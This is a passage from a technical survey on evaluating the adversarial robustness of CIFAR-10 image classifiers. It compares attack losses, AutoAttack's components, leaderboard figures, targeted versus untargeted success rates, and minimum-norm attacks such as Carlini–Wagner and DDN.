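The margin loss always steers the attack toward the wrong class that currently scores highest, even if the attack can't reach that class within the perturbation budget. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem with a three-class model that takes a single number as input and whose correct class is 0. Moving the input to the right raises class 1 relative to class 0, but not quite enough to overtake it, while moving the input to the left raises class 2 above class 0 just before the perturbation reaches its limit.

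Each logit difference is a straight line, and the margin loss is the higher of the two lines, which makes a V. If PGD starts to the right of the V's lowest point, it climbs to the right and ends on a correctly classified input. With the lowest point in the middle of the allowed range, a random start succeeds half the time and two starts succeed 75% of the time. Two runs that each follow one line always succeed. The multi-target attack does this for all the wrong classes, with one loss for each:

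$$L_t = z_t - z_y \qquad (t \neq y)$$

Gowal and colleagues proved that one run per wrong class is enough if the logits are linear functions of the image within the budget and the set of allowed changes is convex, as the ℓ∞ set is. Every local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is a global maximum, so each run reaches the true maximum for its class. The largest of these maxima is the largest possible margin, which is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee, because the largest of several linear functions can have several local maxima.

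They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two random starts succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that an allowed change could cause to be misclassified, but on only 92.4% of those that could be pushed into just one wrong class. The multi-target attack succeeded on all of them. Ordinary PGD therefore fails more often when few wrong classes are reachable, as happens with a robust model.

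Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models are nearly linear near a test image. They compared PGD with the multi-target attack on Mądry and colleagues' model, using the same number of gradient steps for both. PGD had 180 random starts of 1,000 steps each, and the multi-target attack had 20 starts for each of nine classes. The model's accuracy was 44.51% under PGD and 44.05% under the multi-target attack. On a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. Giving PGD more random starts hardly lowered accuracy further.

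The advantage disappeared on Mądry and colleagues' model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and the multi-target attack to 88.43%. That network is much less linear near its test images, so many starts on one loss were more useful than fewer starts on each of nine losses. Gowal and colleagues also constructed cases in which the set of allowed inputs isn't convex and ordinary PGD does better. The theorem gives good reason to expect multi-target attacks to work well on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't guarantee that they find every error.

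### Models that resist one loss

A model can resist untargeted PGD almost completely and still be easy to fool. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with the logits divided by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. They removed the division for testing and attacks. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50 on clean images and under two attacks at 8/255.

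| Training temperature | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the usual value) | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

None of these networks was trained on attacked images. If PGD were the only test, the network trained at temperature 100 would seem far more robust than any model on RobustBench. The Carlini–Wagner attack removes most of that apparent robustness, reducing the network's accuracy to 37.32%. That figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and the attack was evidently not very strong as run, since the ordinary network kept 19.19% accuracy under it but 0% under PGD.

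Xuan and colleagues explain that high-temperature training places an image at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes. The cross-entropy gradient is then weak and points toward a blend of all nine. The vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein describe probably contributes too. A network trained on logits divided by 100 needs logits about 100 times as far apart to become equally confident, and PGD then uses those logits without dividing them.

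Aiming at one class avoids the blend. Xuan and colleagues state that the networks have no special resistance to targeted attacks, but they report no separate figures for these attacks. They also count DLR as effectively targeted because it automatically selects the leading wrong class. They therefore use "untargeted" to describe the direction of an attack's search rather than its criterion for success.

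In a small further test, they applied the temperature during adversarial training, but only to the part of the loss computed on clean images. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 42.6% at temperature 1 to 48.5% at temperature 100. They tested these models only with PGD, which had overestimated robustness at high temperatures in the first experiment, so the gain may not reflect real robustness.

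### The four parts of AutoAttack

Because each attack can fail where another succeeds, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. They fixed all the settings so that evaluators have nothing to tune.

1. APGD on cross-entropy. Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. It runs for 100 steps, untargeted.
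2. Targeted APGD. The same search uses the targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes. This is a multi-target attack.
3. Targeted FAB. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a chosen one, again for nine classes. AutoAttack counts the result if it fits within the budget.
4. Square. This attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it improves the loss. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

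Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The table, from tests by Croce and Hein, instead gives the robust accuracy after each attack is run alone on all the images. The last two rows are defences with a different design, and the final one was tested with a maximum perturbation of 0.031.

| CIFAR-10 model | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
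|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| ResNet-50 from the Robustness library | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 58.12% | 49.25% |
| Trained with extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

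On the first three models, targeted APGD accounts for nearly all the successful attacks, and the other attacks together break between 1 and 24 more images out of 10,000. On the model with adversarial interpolation training, the cross-entropy attack overestimates robust accuracy by 35 points. Against k-winners-take-all, which replaces the network's smooth responses with abrupt ones, FAB fails on every image, and Square, which uses no gradients, does better than all three gradient-based attacks. Attacks without gradients normally do worse, so this result is a sign of gradient masking.

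Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of APGD after comparing it with an untargeted one on the DLR loss. The targeted version left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 44.28% accuracy under the targeted version and 46.03% under the untargeted one, and on one other defence the gap reached 12.5 percentage points. The targeted version had a slight advantage in the comparison because it had nine runs per image, while the untargeted one had five.

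The full AutoAttack set gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The exception was a model whose original evaluators had used PGD with 180 restarts, which gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) added the four parts one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of all images on which the attacks succeeded at 8/255 without random starts. This share includes images that the model misclassified before any attack.

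| Attacks used | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Model with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the three adversarially trained models, targeted APGD raised the success rate by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, while FAB and Square together added at most 0.1 points. FAB and Square also took about three quarters of the running time. On the WideResNet, the first two attacks took 556 seconds and all four took 2,449 seconds. On the model with masked gradients, however, Square alone added almost 11 points.

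Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two parts aren't worth the computation on models without gradient masking. That is reasonable for tracking a familiar kind of model during development. But an evaluator of a new defence doesn't know beforehand whether it masks gradients, and Square is the part that can reveal it.

### Progress on the leaderboard

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench at 8/255 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' entry. These entries from the April 2026 leaderboard show some of the steps. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a width multiplier.

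| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

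More than half of the gain had come by 2019, and the leader in April 2026 was still a model from 2024. Additional images account for much of the improvement. The 2020 paper also trained the same architecture without the additional images and reached 57.14%, almost nine points less. Network size also matters. The 2024 paper's smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8 that also used 300 million synthetic images, reached 71.59%.

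These figures are all upper bounds, so part of the rise could in principle come from models that are merely harder to attack with AutoAttack. The leaderboard allows a partial check, because the original evaluators of eleven entries had added a separate multi-target attack to AutoAttack, and RobustBench lists their lower result. The extra attack reduced robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or 1 to 13 images out of 10,000. The two approaches also gave similar results on Mądry and colleagues' model, with robust accuracy of 44.03% under the strongest combination of attacks tried by Gowal and colleagues and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

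More searching of the same kind finds very little on these models, which is good evidence that the 30-point rise isn't an artefact of too few steps or restarts. It is weaker evidence that a different kind of attack would also find little, because the added attack uses the same method as the multi-target attack already in AutoAttack. Attacks designed for particular defences have lowered the scores of a few other entries by several points.

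### How much a small difference means

Robust accuracy on 10,000 test images is an estimate of robust accuracy on all images of the same kind. If a share r of n images withstands the attack, the standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For the leader's 73.71%, the standard error is 0.44 points on 10,000 images and 1.4 points on 1,000. About 95% of the time, the estimate falls within two standard errors of the true value, so the leader's robust accuracy on new images of the same kind, under the same attacks, is probably between 72.8% and 74.6%. The rise from 44% is far larger than this margin of error, but a gap of 0.4 points between neighbouring entries is within it.

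Comparisons between attacks on the same model and the same images are more precise, because most images give the same result under both attacks and cancel out. Only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't matter. If there are b images of one sort and c of the other, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Liu and colleagues published the overlap between two attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-34. PGD broke 56.55% of the test images and the Carlini–Wagner attack broke 56.28%. Both attacks broke 5,471 images, PGD alone broke 184, and Carlini–Wagner alone broke 157, so together they broke 58.12%. Because both attacks were run on the same images, the 0.27-point difference between them has a standard error of 0.18 points, rather than the 0.70 it would have with separate sets of images. The difference is still too small to show that either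 attack is better in general.

Sampling error doesn't affect the measured gain from adding an attack to an existing set when both are tested on the same images. If the multi-target attack breaks 13 images that AutoAttack missed in a set of 10,000, AutoAttack's robust accuracy for that set was too high by 0.13 points. Sampling error matters only when someone generalizes from those 13 images to others.

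### Recent claims of stronger attacks

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it succeeds on more images than PGD and APGD. This result is convincing only if the attacks had the same budget, their success rates use the same denominator, and the comparison includes the strongest existing attack.

The attack that Liu and colleagues propose, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), addresses the problem in their two-image example. It works in stages. The first lowers the probability of the correct class, much as PGD does. Later stages try to concentrate the freed probability on one wrong class. While the attack is still failing, they climb on

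$$\frac{P_\tau - P_y}{P_\tau - P_{(n)}}$$

where P_y is the probability of the correct class, P_τ is the highest probability of any wrong class, and P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th highest of all. The numerator is negative, so a larger denominator also raises the loss, and the attack gains by pushing down the n-th class. The formula resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits. Stages 2 to 5 push down the second- to fifth-ranked classes in turn, and then the cycle starts again.

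Liu and colleagues tested SDM on a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training at 8/255. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 at six ℓ∞ budgets:

| Budget | PGD | APGD | SDM | SDM minus APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.53% | 31.81% | 33.21% | +1.40 |
| 8/255 | 56.55% | 57.28% | 58.79% | +1.51 |
| 12/255 | 78.79% | 79.79% | 80.16% | +0.37 |
| 16/255 | 92.12% | 92.93% | 92.63% | −0.30 |
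| 20/255 | 97.78% | 98.27% | 97.92% | −0.35 |
| 24/255 | 99.43% | 99.60% | 99.46% | −0.14 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, APGD has a higher success rate than SDM from 16/255 upward, although they write that SDM has the highest rate at every budget. At the usual 8/255, SDM broke 151 more of this model's images than APGD did. That difference is about twelve times the paired standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

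The success rates are percentages of all test images. They appear to count images that the model already misclassifies as successes, because the paper's ImageNet results list "success rates" between 21% and 49% for no attack. SDM's 58.79% therefore corresponds to a robust accuracy of 41.21%.

The choice of baseline attack makes the most difference. APGD is one part of AutoAttack, and the table apparently uses its cross-entropy version, since the APGD results stay close to PGD's throughout. The paper's appendix adds the full AutoAttack at 8/255 and a modified AutoAttack in which SDM replaces APGD. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training.

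| Training method | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% | 59.02% |
| MART | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% | 55.35% |
| HAT | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% | 53.78% |
| LOAT | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% | 51.80% |

SDM beats APGD by up to five points, but it beats the full AutoAttack on only one of the four models, by nine images. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used twice as many steps and a larger network, and found SDM ahead of AutoAttack by 0.2 to 0.7 points on TRADES, MART, HAT and LOAT. They also ran APGD with the DLR loss, which cut SDM's largest lead over APGD on these models from 5.5 points to 2.0.

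SDM appears to be about as strong as AutoAttack and, by the 2026 estimate, uses 15% to 20% of the compute. Including it in AutoAttack makes the attack succeed on another 0.3 to 0.5% of images. This is a useful improvement, but it would lower a leaderboard figure by less than a percentage point.

*MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary attack that keeps a population of 30 perturbations and combines them in pairs. To combine two perturbations, it draws a curve between them, uses the model's gradients to bend the curve toward high loss, and takes new candidates from points along it. Simply mixing the pixels of two successful perturbations often destroys their effect.

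The MoCo-EA attack succeeded on 40.5% of the 8,703 test images that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the Robustness library classifies correctly, compared with 39.6% for PGD and 40.3% for AutoAttack on the same images. Its lead over AutoAttack is only about 17 images, and one can't calculate the paired standard error of that difference without knowing how many images both attacks succeeded on.

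The AutoAttack figure itself looks too low. Croce and Hein report 87.03% clean and 49.25% robust accuracy for what appears to be the same model, since 87.03% of 10,000 is exactly 8,703 images. Those figures imply that AutoAttack succeeds on

$$\frac{87.03 - 49.25}{87.03} = 43.4\%$$

of the initially correct images, or 3,778 of them. MoCo-EA's 40.5% is about 3,525. Measured against the published result at 8/255, the new attack is therefore about 250 images behind AutoAttack instead of 17 ahead. The first part of AutoAttack, APGD on cross-entropy, would by itself give 40.6%, close to what Kim and colleagues obtained for the whole set. Their run may have left out the targeted parts or used different settings.

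Kim and colleagues report a much larger advantage for MoCo-EA on a model that first rounds each pixel value to one of six levels, which removes nearly all useful gradients. MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of the initially correct images, PGD on 13.5% and AutoAttack on 0.0%. The AutoAttack result is hard to believe, because its Square component needs no gradients and its first component is a form of PGD. MoCo-EA may well handle rounding better than PGD does, but outperforming an AutoAttack run with no successes doesn't establish that it is stronger than AutoAttack.

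## Targeted and untargeted results on the same models

AutoAttack and the leaderboard count any wrong class as a success. Fewer studies have run both untargeted and targeted attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models, and their results show how much harder it is to force one particular wrong class. Most of these studies date from 2017 to 2021, when the best models were much less robust than the current leaders.

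### A benchmark with both goals

Dong and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Two of the models were adversarially trained at 8/255, one with Mądry and colleagues' method and one with TRADES. For attacks that need a fixed budget, they drew robustness curves by searching for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image. A targeted attack succeeded only if the model predicted the one class they had chosen at random for that image.

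The printed point values are all for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, while the targeted results appear as curves. Under the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, the median distortion was 0.030 for the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and 0.037 for the TRADES model. Their accuracies at a perturbation budget of 8/255 were 48.3% and 56.8%, respectively. Even for a single attack goal, the ranking of the two models depends on the budget. TRADES had the higher accuracy at 0.05 and the lower accuracy at 0.15.

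For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues plot accuracy and success rate separately. The two don't add up to 100%, because the model puts some images in a wrong class other than the target.

### Distance to a chosen class

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports both targeted and untargeted results on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. Its attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, or to any wrong class if the attack is untargeted. It moves in a straight line toward the original image until it reaches the boundary between the two classes, then follows the boundary to the closest point it can find. Because the starting image already meets the attack's goal, the attack rarely fails outright, and its result is the distance from the original image to that point.

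The table gives median distortions over 1,000 images. Its ℓ1 and ℓ0 figures are 3,072 times the paper's because the paper divides its own by the number of values in an image.

| Norm | Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Boundary-following attack | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| ℓ1 | Boundary-following attack | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
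| ℓ1 | Elastic-net attack | 8.8 | 21.4 | 2.4 |
| ℓ0 | Boundary-following attack | 7 values | 9 values | 1.3 |

In ℓ2, reaching a chosen class took a perturbation about 60% larger than causing any error, and the two attacks gave closely matching results. In ℓ1, the targeted perturbation was 2.4 times as large as the untargeted one with the elastic-net attack, but only 1.3 times as large with the stronger attack. Most of the apparent gap in ℓ1 arose because the elastic-net attack did especially badly at targeted attacks, which are harder.

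The ℓ∞ results are harder to compare because the budgets differ. The paper set each budget so that the best attack would leave roughly half the images correctly classified, which meant 0.03 for untargeted attacks and 0.06 for targeted ones. The best attack left 57.0% accuracy in the untargeted test and 37.6% in the targeted test, but the lower figure doesn't show that targeted attacks are stronger, because they were allowed twice the perturbation. These accuracies imply that the median perturbation is above 0.03 for untargeted attacks and below 0.06 for targeted ones, so for these attacks the targeted median is less than twice the untargeted median.

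The paper refers only to "a given target class" and gives no rule for choosing it, so the ratios could describe a typical wrong class or one that is unusually easy or hard to target.

### The same comparison on an ordinary network

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced the elastic-net attack and did vary the target. For an original image x₀ and a target t, the attack minimizes

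$$c\,f(x,t) + \beta\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert_1 + \lVert x-x_0\rVert_2^2$$

where f is Carlini and Wagner's logit objective, and c and β set the weights. With β at zero, this is the Carlini–Wagner attack. A larger β concentrates the change in fewer values.

Their CIFAR-10 figures are for an ordinarily trained network that Carlini and Wagner designed. They attacked 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. The attacks below succeeded on at least 99.9% of them, so excluding failures hardly biases the mean distortions.

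| Attack and norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.209 | 0.392 | 0.546 |
| Elastic-net, ℓ1 | 2.60 | 6.07 | 8.99 |
| Iterated FGSM, ℓ∞ | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.032 |

The 0.209 agrees with the earlier estimate of about 0.21 for Carlini and Wagner's own network without its misclassified images.

The last row is the most useful for comparison with robust models. On this ordinary network, the mean distance to even the hardest class was 0.032, almost exactly the usual budget of 8/255. An attacker with that budget can therefore make the network predict nearly any class they choose, so targeted and untargeted success rates will be close.

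A single step of FGSM succeeded on 100% of images for the easiest target, 52.3% for a random target and 0.6% for the hardest, even though Chen and colleagues let the perturbation budget grow to the full pixel scale. Iterating the same method reached 100% in all three cases, so the target classes were reachable and the failures came from taking only one step in a fixed direction.

*EAD* also reports results for adversarial training, but only on MNIST. Chen and colleagues added 9,000 adversarial examples to the training set once instead of generating new ones during training. After training with Carlini–Wagner examples, the mean ℓ2 distortion for random targets rose from 1.97 to 2.47, and the attack still succeeded every time. These results provide little evidence about adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models.

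### How the gap closes as the budget grows

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues attacked a new adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 100 steps of targeted PGD. Its accuracy was 87.8% on clean images, 78.8% at a budget of 5/255, 61.6% at 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255.

The 61.6% is higher than the 59.53% that RobustBench lists for a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images. But the ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, which has nearly the same clean accuracy as this network, has 51.72% accuracy under untargeted APGD on cross-entropy and 49.25% under AutoAttack. If the two networks are about equally robust, the 61.6% is 10 to 12 points too high because the attack was targeted.

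The difference between targeted and untargeted results shrinks at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues' untargeted PGD left their ResNet-34 with 43.5% accuracy at 8/255 and 7.9% at 16/255, so the gap to Crawford and colleagues' targeted figures falls from 18 points to 6. Part of the gap comes from comparing two different networks, but it should narrow as the budget grows, because the attacker can reach the nearest wrong class first and eventually all the others. On an ordinary network, the attacker can mostly reach any class by 8/255. An adversarially trained network requires a budget several times as large, so targeted and untargeted attacks still give clearly different results at the usual budget.

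Crawford and colleagues state that they drew targets at random in a related experiment, but in the captions of their accuracy tables they say only that the attack was targeted. The rule they used to choose targets can be inferred from the accuracies. If they picked each target at random from the nine classes other than the model's prediction, the target for an already misclassified image would be the correct class one time in nine, and a successful attack would make the prediction correct. With a budget large enough to reach every target, accuracy should fall to one ninth of the clean error rate and stay there.

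| Network | Clean accuracy | One ninth of clean error | Accuracy at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 0.66% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 1.36% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary training on a "non-robust" dataset | 81.5% | 2.06% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training on a "robust" dataset | 84.5% | 1.72% | 1.7% |

The agreement on all four networks, the last two of which were trained on altered copies of CIFAR-10, makes it very likely that the targets were chosen at random. The attack seems to have reached almost every target, so the adversarially trained network's 1.4% accuracy at 32/255 probably comes from targets that happened to be the correct class, not from remaining robustness.

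### Which errors are within reach

A single targeted success rate averages over class pairs whose individual rates differ widely. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) measured four pairs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its attack changes an image until a separate network's internal representation of it resembles that of a random image from the target class, without using the tested network's gradients. The experiment used two versions of this attack, one built on an ordinary network and one on an adversarially trained network. The table gives the higher of the two success rates for three of the pairs.

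| Original → target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → cat | 80.4% | 26.0% |
| Automobile → airplane | 54.1% | 2.6% |
| Airplane → automobile | 76.7% | 2.0% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by a factor of 3 for dog to cat and by a factor of 20 to 40 for the other two. Some of the 26.0% may be dogs that the network classified as cats without any attack. All these rates are lower bounds, because an attacker with access to the network's gradients should do better. Even so, an adversarially trained network evidently protects much better against some errors than against others.

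*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) used direct access to a ResNet-18 to run twenty-step PGD at 8/255 from every class toward each of the other nine. Images of the six animal classes were easier to turn into one another, and crossing between animals and vehicles was harder, especially after adversarial training. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) found similarly that another network trained at 8/255 misclassified vehicles as other vehicles more often than as animals. The paper used this division to build a two-stage classifier whose first stage only separates living from non-living things.

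The division into animals and vehicles is too coarse to predict every pair, since automobile and airplane are both vehicles and the attack rarely turned one into the other. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, give a finer picture. They ran untargeted APGD on 19 published models and recorded which wrong class each image ended in. The errors fell mostly into a few pairs, and they went in both directions about equally:

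- cat and dog
- automobile and truck
- airplane and ship
- deer and frog
- deer and bird

Some of these pairs look alike, and others, such as airplane and ship, tend to share a background.

The vulnerable images also overlap between models. Under attack, the 17 most robust models all classified the same 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly and the same 2,471 incorrectly. The images they all got right are mostly vehicles and horses, and the ones they all got wrong are mostly birds, cats, deer and dogs. A model's robust accuracy is therefore an average over classes that differ widely in how often attacks succeed.

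The class where an untargeted attack ends doesn't show which other classes the attacker could have reached. If an attack on a cat image stops at "dog", "frog" might have been possible too. Schwinn and colleagues suspected that concentrating on a few classes makes untargeted attacks weaker, so they designed a loss that adds random noise to the model's outputs to push the search in more directions. Combined with a rescaling of the logits, it lowered accuracy more than three standard losses did on all 19 models, with a median improvement of about half a point over the best of the three. This suggests that pursuing only the likeliest class misses few successes on most models.

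These class-pair results come from models that perform well below the current best, so the rates may not apply to the best models, though cats and dogs probably remain hard to separate. RobustBench's robust accuracy figures can't be used to check this because they don't show which wrong class an attack produced.

### How the choice of target changes the rate

The differences between class pairs are large enough that the rule for choosing targets can matter as much as the attack. Running the attack toward all nine other classes gives the most information, because one can report the results as a matrix of pairs, an average, or an untargeted rate. Using one random target per image estimates the average over pairs.

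Another common rule is to target the next class in the list, so that class 3 becomes class 4 and the last class becomes the first. Crawford and colleagues used it to build one of their training sets. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so the success rate under this rule depends on how the class names are spelled. Every airplane is assigned the target "automobile", every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". Eight of the ten assignments stay within animals or within vehicles, compared with 47% of random ones, which should make the attack easier. However, the attack should be harder because none of the ten is among the five pairs that Schwinn and colleagues found most often.

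The least likely class, the one with the lowest logit on the clean image, usually gives something close to the hardest target. The runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit, usually gives something close to the easiest, but the two can differ. If the logits are nearly linear around the image, as Gowal and colleagues found for adversarially trained models, the ℓ∞ distance at which class t overtakes the correct class y is about

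$$d_t \approx \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes when every pixel value moves in the most helpful direction. Suppose "dog" is 2 behind "cat" with a slope of 50, and "deer" is 3 behind with a slope of 100. "Dog" is the runner-up, but it needs a change of 0.04, or about 10/255. "Deer" needs only 0.03, which is within the usual budget. An evaluation that targeted only the runner-up would wrongly count this image as robust.

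### Why one random target overstates robustness

Even a perfect attack with one random target per image may succeed only one ninth as often as an untargeted one. If vulnerable images can be pushed into two of the nine wrong classes on average, it succeeds two ninths as often. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' model with 44.04% robust accuracy, so at least 55.96% of images are vulnerable, and two ninths of that is 12.4%. Subtracting this rate from 100% and reporting the result as robust accuracy would give 87.6%, which is higher than the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

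The attack made the model classify 26.0% of dog images as cats. If it also succeeded on 2% of dog images for each of the other eight target classes, an attack with a random target class would succeed (26 + 8 × 2)/9 = 4.7% of the time. The model would appear to withstand the attack on 95% of dog images, even though the attacker can make it misclassify at least 26%.

Counting every error under the targeted attack, as Crawford and colleagues' accuracy figures appear to do, reduces the overstatement of robustness, because an image pushed toward "frog" but classified as "cat" counts as an error. Some overstatement remains because the attack uses its perturbation budget to move the image toward "frog" and may not cross any decision boundary, even when a perturbation toward "cat" within the same budget would have.

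### Which rate to use

The untargeted rate, preferably from a multi-target attack, shows whether an attacker can make the model err. The targeted rate matters when the attacker gains only from a particular answer. Even then, the relevant figure is usually the rate for that specific pair of classes rather than the average over random targets, which hides differences between pairs. In the experiment above, an attacker who needs a dog to pass as a cat has a 26% chance of success, while one who needs an automobile to pass as an airplane has less than a 3% chance.

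For a system that only has to tell vehicles from animals, an attack on a truck should count as a success when the model predicts any of the six animal classes. Evaluators can calculate this success rate if they attack toward all nine incorrect classes and keep the outcomes for each image.

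## Searching for the smallest perturbation

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, which is harder than searching for an error within a fixed size limit. PGD keeps a change within its limit by cutting back any excess, but no similarly simple correction moves an image across the model's decision boundary. A minimum-norm attack has to reach the boundary and keep the change small at the same time.

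### Weighing distance against misclassification

Carlini and Wagner put both aims into one quantity. For a target class t, their attack looks for the change δ that minimizes

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\right)$$

The function f is positive while another class has a higher logit than t, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets how much weight misclassification gets relative to distance. If c is too small, staying close to the original image lowers the total more than moving toward t does, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search takes the steepest route toward t and ends farther from the original image than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the distortions grew.

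Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds. They use a binary search over 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. The resulting distortion was within 5% of the lowest found with any c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

This method also explains why objectives based on logits did better in their comparison. With an objective based on the target's probability, the gradient was roughly half a million times larger at the closest adversarial example than at the original image, so a constant large enough to get the search started is far too large near the boundary. The target's logit changes almost linearly between the two points, so one constant can work for the whole search.

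The best constant c differs from image to image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on handwritten digits, a 65,000-fold range, and adversarially trained models often needed larger values. Searching for c takes a lot of computation. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner attack took about 36,000 gradient computations and half an hour for a batch of 1,000 images.

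### Moving the radius in and out

Rony and colleagues replaced the constant with a radius that changes during the search. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), starts at the original image with an ℓ2 radius of 1 and repeats three steps:

1. **Adjust the radius.** If the current image fools the model, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.
2. **Take a gradient step.** Move the image a set distance in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss fastest.
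3. **Rescale.** Stretch or shrink the whole perturbation so that its length equals the new radius, and cut any value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. The radius is multiplied by 0.95 after a success and by 1.05 after a failure. Near the boundary, successes and failures tend to alternate, and each pair multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius slowly shrinks while the search tests both sides. A hundred consecutive reductions would bring the radius from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find a change of one level in one colour value.

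On the same CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of DDN took 4.7 seconds for 1,000 images and gave a median ℓ2 distortion of 0.133, compared with 0.145 for the full Carlini–Wagner attack. On handwritten digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack still found slightly smaller perturbations, even when DDN ran for 1,000 steps.

Fixing the length of every perturbation works in ℓ2 but hinders the search in norms that favor changing only a few values. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, an attack that works in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. FMN shrinks only perturbations that exceed the radius, and its loss is the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy.

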